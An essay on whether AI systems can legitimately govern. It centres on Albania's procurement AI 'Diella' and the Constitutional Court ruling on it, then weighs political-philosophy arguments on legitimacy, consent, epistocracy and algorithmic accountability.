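Letting the system draft the criteria might help, because it could base them on what similar contracts normally require, but those contracts may be corrupt. If rigged tenders regularly make the state pay €1.3 million for roads worth €1 million, a maximum price based on past payments would also be about €1.3 million. To find out whether procurement had become less corrupt, investigators would need an independent estimate of what each road should have cost.

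### The Constitutional Court's ruling

The opposition Democratic Party challenged the two decrees in the Constitutional Court. Its 39 MPs argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given Rama responsibilities that had no basis in the constitution or the law. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) reproduces the court's announcement, which considers three kinds of case the court can hear.

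| Kind of case | Why the challenge did not qualify |
|---|---|
| Whether a general legal rule is compatible with the constitution | The disputed clauses applied to one person, Rama, and set no general rule |
| A dispute between state bodies over their powers | The 39 members were not a party to such a dispute and it had not directly harmed them |
| Whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office | There was no actual constitutional officeholder to review |

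The challenge therefore failed on jurisdiction and standing (the right to bring a case), and the decrees remain in force. The court did not decide whether the president was entitled to issue them.

Diella kept its title partly because it is not legally a minister. In its full reasoning, published on 9 November, the court described Diella as an AI platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026) reports that the court also found that the decrees had not appointed Diella to the Council of Ministers.

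The court also said that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, and that the body or official to whom the law gives a power always remains responsible and accountable for it. It wanted any such use of AI to have a clear legal basis, human oversight and safeguards against bias. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), it must also be possible to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data. How strictly these principles will bind a future government is uncertain, because the court set them out while dismissing the case.

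Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have examined the substance of the case, because a minister must be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility. They also denied that presenting Diella as a minister was only a matter of image. The judges disagreed about whether to strike down the decrees, but neither side accepted that an AI could hold the office.

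Even after the ruling, a company that loses a tender may not know who is legally responsible for the decision. The court's principle requires that there be such a person, but ABC Color reports that the government never named one for Diella's decisions. Rama is responsible for running the system, while another official will presumably sign the contract.

### AI candidates and the voters

Rama appointed Diella, but a few people have asked voters to choose an AI. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama City, in western Tokyo, promising to let AI guide the city's policies. He came third of three, with about 4,000 votes to the winner's 34,600. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as the human representative of "AI Steve", a chatbot that was to develop policies from conversations with residents. He won 179 votes. The same year, Victor Miller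 ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to leave the decisions to a chatbot called VIC. He received about 3% of the primary vote and did not reach the final round.

AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* argues that the failure of AI candidates is probably inevitable because politics needs humans. Three defeats are too few to show this. Independent candidates with little money usually lose, and some voters may have thought these campaigns were publicity stunts. The legal candidate in each case was also a human, who could have ignored the AI once in office.

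A victory would not have supported the argument from results, because an AI that voters had chosen over human rivals and could reject at the next election would have something close to democratic authorization. The candidates also had no record of good results in government, and their campaigns asked for votes rather than claiming that votes were unnecessary.

### Can an AI meet the terms set for technocrats?

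Human technocrats also govern without being elected, but Bovens's and Tucker's standards require them to give reasons for their decisions, face questions, bear consequences and leave elected politicians able to take their powers back. An AI would have to meet the same standards.

Giving reasons seems the easiest of these conditions for an AI to meet. A chatbot can write a fluent explanation of why a bid lost, but the explanation may not describe how the system reached the result. Human officials also make up reasons afterwards, but an AI is easier to test. Auditors can submit the same bid a hundred times under different company names and see whether the score changes, which they cannot do with an official who remembers the first bid. An AI could therefore meet this condition better than many humans if auditors had access to it. DW reported in October 2025 that the government had given no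 details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision.

Facing questions is harder for an AI minister. A chatbot can answer questions, but parliament watched a recording of Diella and could not ask any. A live session would have helped only partly, because the government controls how the system responds. When the chair of the US Federal Reserve testifies, senators can compare the answers with earlier testimony and hold the chair to them, and misleading Congress can be a crime. Nobody could hold Diella to an answer in this way, and its operators could change the answer before the next session. Rama joked at a conference in Berlin that Diella was his daughter and "very loyal to her father". Loyalty to the prime minister would be a serious fault in an official meant to judge tenders independently.

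A human therefore has to give the account, but it is not obvious who. AKSHI's engineers may understand the system but did not choose the government's goals. The official who signs a contract has the legal power to sign it but may not understand why the system ranked one bidder above the others. A minister can answer to parliament for the whole programme but will know little about a particular contract. Those entitled to an account also need different things. A losing bidder needs the reasons for one decision and a way to challenge it, whereas parliament needs to know how often the system makes mistakes and whom they hurt.

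Diella's speech presented the AI's lack of personal interests as a protection against corruption, and it is one, since the software has no desire for personal gain. But for the same reason, no threat of prison, disgrace or dismissal can give it a motive to behave well. Engineers can correct a faulty system, which may prevent the next mistake more reliably than punishing an official would. Correction does not, however, compensate a company that lost a contract because of the mistake, or deter people from tampering with the data. The consequences have to fall on people or institutions, as they did when prosecutors charged the heads of AKSHI.

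Whether an AI official can be removed depends on who has the right to switch it off. Italy's parliament could bring down Monti and Draghi by withdrawing its support. Albania's parliament could pass a law against Diella or bring down the government, but either would need a majority, and Rama's party holds it. An opposition would face the same obstacle in removing a human minister. Over time, however, Diella may become harder to remove than a human, through the dependence that Wuttke and colleagues warn about. A country can usually find another economist to run its central bank, but it might need years to rebuild a procurement office after handing the work to software.

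### If a minister answers for the system

A defender of AI in government can reply that the AI itself does not have to be accountable. Engineers can audit it, correct it and switch it off, and a named minister can answer for it, as ministers already do for thousands of officials they have never met. Rama has moved in this direction. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* reports that when he announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, he said the process would not end on Diella's screen and losing bidders could check every page by hand. The Constitutional Court's principles also support this approach.

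This is a good reply to the objection about accountability. If the arrangement works, bidders get reasons, parliament can question someone, and voters can punish the government for bad contracts. But then the minister rules, with a mandate from an elected parliament, and the AI is one of her tools. Citizens who accept its recommendations have accepted only delegation by a government they can remove.

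The reply also depends on officials being able to overrule the system in practice. Suppose ten officials have to approve 12,000 recommendations a year. Each official gets about five per working day, which leaves about an hour and a half for each one. That is enough time to read a summary but not to check hundreds of pages of bids. If they approve everything, the AI is deciding who gets the contracts, whoever signs them, and the minister is answering for decisions that no human has properly examined. A minister in an ordinary department rarely examines the files either, but somebody below her has usually read them and can explain what went wrong.

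Random checks could recover some of this control. If the officials reassessed 5% of the contracts (600 a year) from scratch, they would learn how often the AI was wrong, and the minister would have evidence to give parliament. The record would also show how often the officials overruled the system, which would indicate who was governing much better than Diella's title does.

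## Whether public acceptance gives a ruler the right to rule

Suppose that, despite the doubts the polls and experiments raise, an unelected human or AI ruler governed well and most citizens sincerely accepted its rule. The last step of the argument from results is that their acceptance would justify that rule.

Two invented countries make the claim easier to test. In Arden, an unelected government has delivered thirty years of growth. It censors the press and bans rival parties, and 85% of citizens sincerely approve of it. Belmar is a democracy. After an open campaign, 60% of its voters chose in a referendum to let an AI system set taxes and divide the budget. The press and the courts are still independent, and every four years citizens vote on whether parliament should take these decisions back.

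### Believing in a right and having one

Weber studied legitimacy as a belief, and most social scientists have followed him. In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), the political theorist David Beetham calls Weber's influence "an almost unqualified disaster". If legitimacy is only belief, a government can create it through persuasion. On this view, the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because of bad public relations, regardless of what was wrong with how they ruled.

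Beetham argues that power is legitimate if it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is different from people believing that it is legitimate. His example is Britain's electoral system, which can give a party a far larger share of seats than of votes. If the British think parliament should represent the voters, a growing mismatch between votes and seats weakens the system's legitimacy even before anyone complains. Beetham therefore thinks it is a mistake to measure legitimacy by asking people whether they believe in it. He would look instead at a country's laws, its shared values and what its people have publicly done to show consent. The 85% approval in Arden is not evidence of any of these.

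In *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), the philosopher A. John Simmons objects on moral grounds to the idea that public acceptance gives a ruler the right to rule. He defines legitimacy as a state's exclusive right to impose duties on people, to have them obey, and to use force if they refuse. He thinks that on any plausible theory, subjects' loyalty alone cannot give a state these rights, since people have often come to believe in the rights of rulers only because those rulers had irresistible power over them. If loyalty were enough, a government could increase its right to rule by indoctrinating people.

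### Why good service does not create a right to command

Simmons distinguishes justifying a state from showing that it is legitimate. To justify a type of state is to show that it is morally acceptable and better than having no state. A particular state's legitimacy depends on its relationship with each person it commands. Simmons compares the state to a business, whose efficiency does not give it a right to have you as a customer.

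If a company clears the snow from every drive in a street without being asked, and it is cheap and never misses a morning, the households have good reasons to hire it. But it has no right to bill a household that never hired it, let alone to set the price and take the family's car if they refuse to pay.

Good results still matter on this view. Simmons thinks people usually have a moral reason to support a justified state and should not undermine it. But Ardenians would have the same reason to support well-run governments abroad, so their own government's record cannot explain why they owe obedience to it in particular.

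One objection is that a government cannot let each household opt out of the law the way a snow-clearing company can skip a house. The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that people living side by side cannot secure their rights without a common law, so everyone has a duty to accept one. Simmons replies that Kant did not explain why a person who respects her neighbours' rights wrongs them by refusing to accept a common law, or why her duty is to the particular state that claims the land she lives on.

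Many philosophers agree with Kant, and his argument fits the need for common rules better than the business comparison does. But it does little to support the argument from results, because it shows at most that people need a government, and an elected government would also meet that need.

### A real option to refuse

Simmons follows the English philosopher John Locke, who held that nobody comes under political power without consenting to it. The consent may be unwise, but it must be free and informed. Approval does not amount to consent, since a woman may admire how her neighbour brings up his children without agreeing to let him bring up hers. Ardenians approve of their government, but it has never asked for their consent or given them a way to refuse it.

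Belmar's voters could reject the AI, and 40% did. By Simmons's standard, a state can be legitimate for the people who consented and illegitimate for everyone else, so the AI would have no authority over those who voted against it. But few people anywhere have consented to their government in this sense, since most were born under it. Almost every elected government therefore fails the standard too, so it can't explain what is wrong with Arden in particular.

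A less demanding standard would require that citizens as a group had a real alternative, that each had an equal say, and that the losers could try to reverse the result. Belmar meets this standard, but Arden does not. But an alternative is real only if people could live with it. Beetham points out that workers without property can choose between employers but can hardly choose to have no employer. Greek voters in 2015 could reject their creditors' terms but not obtain better ones. If Belmar had held its referendum after its finance ministry collapsed, when only the AI could still pay pensions, a vote in favour would have meant much less.

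### Acceptance that the ruler's power produces

The philosopher Bernard Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, proposed what he called the critical theory principle, under which acceptance of a justification for coercive power does not count if the acceptance was produced by that same power. Williams thought the principle was sound but admitted that it is hard to decide what "produced by" should cover.

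A principle that discounts approval produced by coercive power would discount all approval if it covered everything a government does. Governments pay for hospitals with taxes, which they collect by force, so even a grateful patient's support would be a product of coercive power. Elected governments also run schools that teach children to value elections. One way to narrow the principle is to ask, as Williams did, whether people would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to the rulers' force. Newey discusses this question in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*.

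An Ardenian whose mother recovered in a new state hospital would probably still think well of the hospital if the newspapers were free. But she might stop believing that only the present government could have built it, a belief that censorship has kept her from hearing anyone dispute. Only part of her approval would therefore count, and nobody can measure how much while the censorship continues.

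Some approval still has value under censorship. Beetham describes people as filtering what they hear more than absorbing it, since they compare it with their own experience. When a government controls almost all information, its citizens can come to distrust everything official.

Belmar's referendum easily satisfies the principle, because the AI had no power when people voted to give it some. Later votes may not satisfy it, because the AI could help produce the majorities that kept it in place if it wrote the reports on its own performance or chose which news people saw. Auditors and journalists would need to be able to see its results without its permission.

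Some philosophers reject the principle. Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene, in a defence of Weber that Rossi (2024) describes in *Critical Responsiveness*, argue that rule can be legitimate even when the rulers helped to produce their own support, as long as people see that rule as matching their values. They also argue that Williams cannot consistently hold the principle, because he wanted to derive standards for politics from politics itself instead of from a prior morality, and the claim that rulers should not shape people's values seems to be a moral one. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, also finds a tension between the principle and Williams's wider theory.

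Rossi avoids the inconsistency by treating the principle as one about evidence. Rulers who shape the beliefs by which people judge them are judging their own case, which makes them unreliable judges. His example is the belief that "father knows best", which is unreliable if it comes from growing up in a family that the father controls. This supports only the weaker conclusion that we have a reason to distrust Ardenians' approval, although Arden may in fact be well governed.

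### Shared beliefs and public actions

Beetham sets three conditions for legitimate power. Rulers must gain and use power according to established rules, beliefs shared by rulers and ruled must justify those rules, and the ruled must show their consent through actions. The actions that count as consent vary between societies and may include swearing an oath, voting or taking part in mass campaigns.

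Arden could meet much of this standard. Its laws may give the ruling party power, and rulers and citizens may agree that a government's job is to make the country prosperous. Crowds may also turn out for its parades. Beetham accepts that mass participation can confer legitimacy, but only while people are committed to the cause, so a clerk who marches to get promoted adds none. A vote, by contrast, creates an obligation whatever the voter's motive, much as a signature on a contract does. Arden therefore has to keep its citizens committed, which may be difficult in a recession.

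Belmar meets the standard more clearly, because its citizens believe political authority comes from the people, and they voted to hand over the decisions. But Beetham offers his conditions as a tool for social scientists, who judge a government by its own society's standards. A hereditary king could meet them if his subjects believed in hereditary rule and swore loyalty to him. Meeting Beetham's conditions therefore shows that a ruler's power fits the society's standards, and it takes a further argument to show that the ruler has a moral right to that power.

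### Whether lasting satisfaction is evidence of good rule

A defender of Arden can argue, without relying on consent, that people know their own lives. If they know what their government does and have remained satisfied for decades, it is probably serving their interests. A Stanford dissertation, *Legitimacy and democracy*, goes further and argues that a political order is legitimate to the degree that its subjects widely and voluntarily accept it because of how well it governs.

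Satisfaction is real evidence, but its strength depends on how easily a bad government could also obtain it. Suppose that half of all governments serve their people well and that 90% of these win high approval (the figures are invented). With a free press, only 10% of the bad governments win it too. A government with high approval then has a 90% chance of being a good one:

0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.90

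If censorship raises the share of bad governments with high approval to 60%, the chance falls to 60%:

0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60

We now learn little from the same approval rating, since the chance was already 50% before the survey. The defender's word "informed" therefore matters a great deal, and Arden's government prevents people from being informed. Williams similarly thinks people need free speech partly to know whether their state is treating them acceptably.

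High average satisfaction can also hide the mistreatment of a minority. Williams argues that a state must be able to justify its power to every person over whom it claims authority. Ancient Sparta had no such justification to offer the Helots, whom it held in servitude, and in at least one period Spartan officials formally declared war on them on taking office. If the dissatisfied 15% of Ardenians include an ethnic group that the police beat with impunity, the satisfaction of the other 85% does not justify the state's power to that group. Belmar faces the same danger, because an AI could serve the majority that keeps voting for it at the expense of everyone else, so even a government chosen by vote needs courts and protected rights.

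Even informed and nearly universal satisfaction shows only that a government is doing good, which is what Simmons means by justification, and not that people have given it a right to command them. The dissertation's theory solves this problem by requiring voluntary acceptance. But if a ruler's right depends on people continuing to accept it, the ruler loses that right when they stop. Someone who holds this theory should therefore want people to have a safe way to show that they have changed their minds, and elections are the most familiar one.

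### Delegation that voters can reverse

Belmar's voters have delegated decisions to the AI but kept the power to take them back. The table compares this with a referendum that handed the same decisions to the AI permanently.

| Condition | Delegation that voters can reverse | Permanent delegation |
|---|---|---|
| People have a real option to refuse | Yes, at every vote | Only in the original referendum |
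| The ruler's power did not produce the acceptance | Yes, if the AI does not control the information or the voting | Yes at first, but later acceptance is hard to test |
| The arrangement fits shared beliefs | Yes, if people think authority comes from citizens | Doubtful, because later citizens lose that authority |
| People confirm it by their actions | Yes, repeatedly | Once |

Permanent delegation fails mainly because it binds people who never agreed to it. Fifty years after the referendum, no citizen under 68 would have been old enough to vote in it. Beetham mentions that defenders of serfdom relied on a similar fiction that the serfs' ancestors had consented on their behalf. Even the people who did vote might not be able to bind themselves. The philosopher John Rawls, whom van der Vossen quotes, held that nobody can have an obligation to "autocratic and arbitrary forms of government",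 whatever they have agreed to. An AI that applied published rules consistently might not be arbitrary, but if nobody could remove it, it would be hard to distinguish from an autocrat.

Democracies do bind their future citizens, for instance with constitutions that only a large majority can change. Belmar could reasonably require a two-thirds vote to end the arrangement, or a year's notice, so that people don't abandon the AI after one bad budget. These rules make the decision harder to reverse but still allow people to reverse it legally. The higher the threshold, the closer the arrangement comes to being permanent for everyone who joined the electorate after it was adopted.

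The dependence that Wuttke and colleagues warn about can also make delegation permanent without anyone choosing it. Beetham describes how power can create the conditions that seem to justify it, as when people lack the skills for a job because they have never been allowed to do it. Belmar's voters might likewise be right that they could not manage without the AI, but only because they had given it the work. *Theory of Legitimacy*, a chapter that defends the republican idea of freedom as not being subject to a dominating will, argues that only popular control over the state secures this freedom. By that standard, a right to take decisions back gives voters little protection if nobody can exercise it. Belmar could preserve the ability to exercise it by paying a small team to prepare a full budget every year without the AI.

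As long as voters keep that control, the AI's authority comes from their decision to lend it, and its results are only their reason for doing so. Its position is therefore close to democratic authorization. Arden's government could claim the same authority only after holding a similar vote that it was prepared to lose.

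## Political meritocracy and its extension to rule by AI

In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) complain that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance. Some defenders of unelected rule avoid this mistake by arguing that power should go to whoever would use it best, even if most citizens would choose someone else. Political meritocracy means selecting rulers by tested ability and virtue instead of by popular vote, and epistocracy means giving more political power to people with more knowledge. Philosophers developed both ideas with human rulers in mind, but an AI that made better decisions than any human would seem to be the best-qualified candidate under either.

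### Three proposals for rule by the competent

Daniel Bell's book *The China Model* defends a system with elections at the bottom and selection by merit at the top. In ChinaFile's *Is There a China Model?*, Bell argues that voters in a small community can understand the issues and know the candidates' characters. In a huge country, the issues become more complex at each higher level and mistakes do more harm, so he would choose national leaders for their superior qualities. At the levels in between, he would experiment with different ways of selecting and promoting leaders. ChinaFile's *A New Book Praises China’s Governance Model, But Overlooks Its Politics* quotes his principle that power should follow "ability and virtue".

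Democracies choose experts for narrow domains, whereas Bell wants to choose political leaders by merit, as the philosopher Tongdong Bai points out in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The China Model*. Bell admits that his ideal is still largely theoretical, according to Asia Society's *The China Model*. A harsher review, The National Interest's *Beijing Bull*, calls the model neither real nor possible. China promotes officials through many levels of government, but an ambitious official may gain more from a powerful patron than from a good record. Singapore, which Bell also admires, requires its carefully chosen leaders to win elections.

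Bai himself proposes a compromise. Citizens would elect local governments and the lower house of parliament, while members of the upper house would be chosen by examination or for their experience in government. The upper house could protect people whom voters tend to neglect, such as foreigners and future generations. In a reply to his critics, Bai says his design can be seen as an arrangement for the time before everyone has been lifted up, if that ever happens. If laws needed the approval of both houses, the design would preserve some democratic authorization, because the elected house could block any law.

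In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the American philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) argues that citizens have a right to have any political power over them exercised by competent people and in a competent way. He compares voters to a jury. The Oxford blog Practical Ethics gives the example of jurors who convict a woman because she is Romanian. Nobody thinks she should accept their verdict, and Brennan sees no reason why she should accept a law imposed by equally ignorant or prejudiced voters. He concludes that in most cases only citizens with enough political competence should vote. His *Against democracy* (2016) makes the wider case for judging democracy by its results.

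A test of political knowledge would exclude more poor people than rich ones, and the poor may know things about unemployment or bad housing that the test does not cover. Brennan has also proposed a system that reduces this problem. Everyone votes and takes a test, and statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if it had been well informed.

Suppose a town has 600 renters and 400 homeowners, and 100 renters and 300 homeowners pass the test. A new bus line has the support of 70% of the renters who pass and 30% of the homeowners who pass. If only those who passed could vote, the bus line would lose with 160 votes out of 400, or 40%. If the statisticians give each group its true share of the population, it wins:

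0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%

This calculation assumes that the other 500 renters would agree with the well-informed ones if they knew more, an assumption nobody can check. It is the proposal closest to rule by algorithm because a computer would produce the result, but every citizen would still contribute an opinion.

### The argument behind the proposals

Bell, Bai and Brennan want different institutions, but a simple argument for rule by the competent has four premises:

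1. Some political decisions are better than others, whoever makes them.
2. Some people are reliably better at making them.
3. A society can identify these people and give them power without losing the benefit of their ability.
4. Whoever would make better decisions has the right to make them for everyone.

The last premise is the hardest to defend, and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers its best foundation. On his service conception, authority exists to help people act on reasons they already have. *The Service Conception* gives the main condition, which Raz called the normal justification thesis. Someone has authority over a person if that person would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by trying to follow the authority's commands than by relying on her own judgement.

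Suppose a hiker has to cross mountains where avalanches are common, and she already has a reason to avoid them. She chooses a safe route 80 times out of 100 on her own, and 99 times out of 100 if she obeys a warden. She should therefore obey even when the warden rules out a slope that looks safe to her, because if she overruled the warden whenever they disagreed, she would be relying on her own judgement again.

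Raz adds that an authority is legitimate only where getting the decision right matters more than making it oneself. A matchmaker might choose a better husband for the hiker than she would, but has no right to choose for her. People must also be able to find out whether an authority meets these conditions.

On this account, a ruler could have authority without an election or the consent that Simmons requires, but that authority would vary by person and subject. A pharmacologist may know more than the government about a drug's safety and so have no reason to defer to it on that subject, while her neighbours do have a reason. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, acknowledges that many people found his account implausible and that it may seem too thin. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis does not capture when a democracy's authority is legitimate.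 Most people would say that a citizen ought to pay a tax even if she is right that parliament chose a slightly worse rate than she would have.

The philosopher Daniel Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, uses similar reasoning against epistocracy. An expert's commands are useful because they help people who have difficulty working out what to do themselves. They don't help if it is just as hard to identify the right expert or to work out what the commands require. Viehoff argues that in a society whose members hold different values, citizens may have reason to follow different experts or none, so no expert has authority over everyone. The hiker and the warden agree that she should survive, but a trade unionist and a banker may not agree on which economist to trust, because they want different things from the economy.

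### What an AI would change

An AI would ease some of the usual worries about powerful experts. Like Diella, it would have no personal interests, although the people who ran it would. It could also read every submission to a public inquiry, which no minister has time for. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* gives the example of tax agencies, which often have too few staff to notice connections between different sets of financial records. An algorithm could search all the records and recommend whom to audit.

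Replacing human discretion might also make government fairer. Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automated profiling could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Zarsky also suggests that privileged people may prefer human officials because they expect favourable treatment from them. Danaher does not endorse the argument for automated profiling, since programmers can build their own biases into a system when they turn a task into instructions, but he thinks careful design could reduce bias.

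Auditors can also test an AI's ability more easily than a politician's, but Bell looks for virtue as well as ability. An official can show virtue by refusing a bribe that he badly needs. An AI has no use for money, so it is unclear what would count as the same evidence from it, and good answers to questions about bribery would not provide it.

Other worries become more serious under rule by AI. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) describes how software can concentrate power. Courts in various parts of the United States have used COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested, when deciding whom to detain before trial. The head of the company that makes COMPAS could influence bail decisions in all these places by telling its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Previously, no individual could have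 had such wide influence over bail without going through the legislature or the courts.

Danaher argues that the designers of such a system may not be its real rulers, because some systems may be too complex even for their designers to understand. He adds that rule by designers would not be reassuring anyway, because it would be a form of epistocracy. A government that adopted an AI to escape politicians' private interests could end up depending on those of a software company.

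### AI's record on tasks close to governing

Danaher notes that algorithms already made better predictions than human experts in certain fields before the present generation of AI. Forecasting world events is closer to what a government does, since a minister has to judge whether a war will spread or a bank will fail. Researchers score such forecasts by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If a bank fails, a forecaster who gave the failure an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and one who gave it a 30% chance scores 0.49.

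ForecastBench regularly tests AI models on questions about events that have not yet happened. In October 2025, the best human forecasters were still more accurate than the best models, but the gap was closing. Its organisers projected, with wide uncertainty, that AI would catch up around the end of 2026. An objection to rule by AI should therefore not depend on AI remaining worse than humans at forecasting.

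Even an excellent forecasting record would not show that the forecaster can govern well. A forecaster is given the question, whereas a government has to decide which problems matter and who should bear the burden of solving them. People also change their behavior in response to a government's decisions. For example, a tax office may find that companies with many small foreign payments often evade tax, but once it starts auditing them, the dishonest ones will combine their payments.

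Governments also see the result of only the option they choose. Suppose judges release 600 of 1,000 defendants before trial, and an AI would have released 700, including 150 whom the judges kept in jail. Researchers can check what the released defendants did, but not what those 150 would have done if released. Lazar makes this point about predictions of rearrest and adds that courts could hardly settle it by releasing defendants at random. An AI could therefore have a strong record on the cases researchers can check and an unknown one on the cases where it would change the decision.

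### One expert or many different people

The political theorist Hélène Landemore disputes the claim that a small, able group will decide best. She argues that a group's competence depends on how differently its members think as well as on how able each member is. Ten economists with the same training may all get stuck where a nurse or a bus driver would see a way forward. Since nobody knows in advance which perspectives a problem will require, she favours including everyone.

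A group of people who make different mistakes can be right more often than a more capable individual. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. An AI that is right 90% of the time is much more accurate than any of these people but less accurate than the group. Consulting 101 copies of the AI would not help, because they would all make the same mistakes.

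The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Voters' errors are also not independent, because people read the same news and share the same prejudices. Brennan's case rests on this kind of shared error. Landemore's argument still gives governments reason to be cautious about relying on one system, or on several trained on much the same data. But it allows AI into the group, since an AI that thinks differently from people could improve their joint decisions.

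### Why knowing best does not make someone boss

According to the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, the philosopher David Estlund agrees with supporters of epistocracy that some political questions have correct answers and that some citizens know them better than others. He denies that this knowledge gives those citizens authority over the rest. Estlund argues that even if a small group knew better than anyone else what the state should do, it would not obviously follow that they had a right to rule.

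Estlund calls this mistake the expert/boss fallacy. In a 2006 Cato Unbound debate about giving economists more power, he asked the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He also pointed out that political questions are moral as well as empirical, so his morally wise mother might do better overall than the economists (*Knowing and Ruling*, Cato Unbound, 2006), though her wisdom would not entitle her to rule either.

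Estlund says in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that there can be legitimate bosses. His test is that power over others needs a justification that every qualified point of view could accept. "Qualified" means roughly "reasonable", so a fanatic's objection does not count. Suppose someone proposes to give university graduates extra votes. A reasonable citizen could suspect that graduates share unidentified biases that outweigh the benefits of their education. Her doubt defeats the proposal under Estlund's test, even if it turns out to be wrong.

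An AI would face the same test. A reasonable person could accept that it predicts unemployment better than any economist but still object to how it weighs unemployment against inflation. A better forecasting record would not resolve this objection, because it isn't about the forecasts.

Mulligan replies that Estlund's standard would also defeat democracy, since reasonable people can object to any political system. Estlund can answer that equal votes do not require anyone to accept that other citizens know better, but this may not satisfy someone who thinks majorities often decide badly. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Estlund on Epistocracy* that the objection does not block every form of epistocracy. Danaher uses his work to point out that experts' superiority may be limited to a few decisions or a short time. It is easier to imagine all reasonable people accepting an AI that times traffic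 lights than one that sets taxes.

Brennan instead gives up the claim that knowledge confers authority. In a 2011 comment on the economics site Econlib, he defends what he calls an anti-authority tenet, that a person's incompetence is a reason not to subject others to that person's power. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, he accepts that restricting the vote may fail Estlund's test but considers it less unjust than letting everyone vote.

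The anti-authority tenet avoids the expert/boss fallacy, but it offers much weaker support for rule by AI. If the tenet is right, it counts against letting incompetent voters or ministers decide, but it does not follow that whoever is most competent may rule, just as dismissing a bad jury does not entitle the best lawyer to deliver the verdict.

### Equality under an AI

Other philosophers object to epistocracy because it treats citizens as unequal. Thomas Christiano argues that people must be treated as equals and be able to see that they are. Everyone makes mistakes about justice and tends to understand their own interests better than other people's. A ruling group would therefore probably favour its own interests unintentionally, and those outside it could not tell whether it had. Equal votes protect each person against this in a way that everyone can see.

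Niko Kolodny objects to social inferiority. If some citizens have more say than others over laws that everyone must obey, they stand above the rest, however kindly they use their power. Wall suggests that Bai's system is compatible with people's basic moral equality but not with this ideal of social equality.

Kolodny's objection is harder to apply to an AI that nobody controls, because citizens would be equal in having no political power, as they would be if a lottery decided the laws. But somebody has to choose the AI's goals, maintain it and decide when to replace it, and those people would have power over everyone else. If citizens chose its goals together and could replace it, they would keep their share of power, as Belmar's voters did.

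Lazar thinks that a community should not only treat its members as equals but also be able to shape the terms on which they live together. Rule by AI would take away that ability even if no human controlled the AI. He thinks people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. He therefore denies that competence alone gives anyone the right to govern, and requires democratic authorization as well.

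### Whether citizens must be able to understand the decision

Danaher uses the term "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. The term covers much more than an AI that replaces parliament. In a tax office, an algorithm might select people for audit only when an official asks, make recommendations constantly while officials can overrule it, or run the whole process alone. Even in the first two cases, officials may be unable to question a recommendation they do not understand.

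Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses. People used to store books with books and furniture with furniture, so anyone could learn where to look. Amazon's software instead puts each item wherever there is space, which wastes less room. Workers know why the company uses the system, but they can't find anything without its directions. Danaher fears that governments could similarly adopt one useful system after another until citizens can neither understand how they are governed nor take a meaningful part in it. He argues that this would threaten legitimacy, which he thinks depends on procedures as well as results. If a government uses a system to find tax evaders, for example, he thinks people must be able to examine the factors it uses as well as know that it works.

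One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose an effective drug that doctors can't explain over a less effective one that they can. Lazar answers that medicine has three advantages that government often lacks: researchers can test the drug in trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. This suggests that governments can tolerate an opaque system where similar conditions hold. A flood-warning model meets all three fairly well, while a system that decides who receives disability benefits may meet none.

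Lazar bases the duty to explain on what he calls publicity. Reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether those who govern them have authority and are using it properly. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, averaged people's income over time to identify supposed overpayments of benefits, then automatically demanded repayment. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits while out of work in the second, averaging over 26 fortnights would make it appear that she had earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. Once people learned how the system worked, they could see that the government had no lawful basis for the calculation, which they could not have seen from the total amount recovered.

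Lazar responds to the objection that it is unfair to demand more of an AI when humans also invent reasons after the event. He argues that citizens need to know which rules and evidence an official used, whether similar cases got similar treatment, and who authorised the decision, but do not need access to the official's private thoughts. He thinks governments could already provide such explanations for many automated systems.

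Another problem is that many AI systems judge people by how closely they resemble others. The police can fine a driver because a camera recorded her speeding, but not because she owns a kind of car whose drivers often speed. If a system refuses her a licence because similar people had accidents, its reason is statistical and may have nothing to do with how she drives. Publishing the full calculation would not solve this problem.

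Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, disagrees with Danaher about why opacity matters. He argues that opacity makes human rule illegitimate only because it leads rulers to violate the public's rights and their own obligations to the public. Algorithms do not seem to have obligations in the relevant sense, so he thinks the usual standards apply to them with less force and critics need another basis for objecting. But the ministers who install an algorithm do have obligations to the public, and they cannot escape those obligations by handing over the decision.

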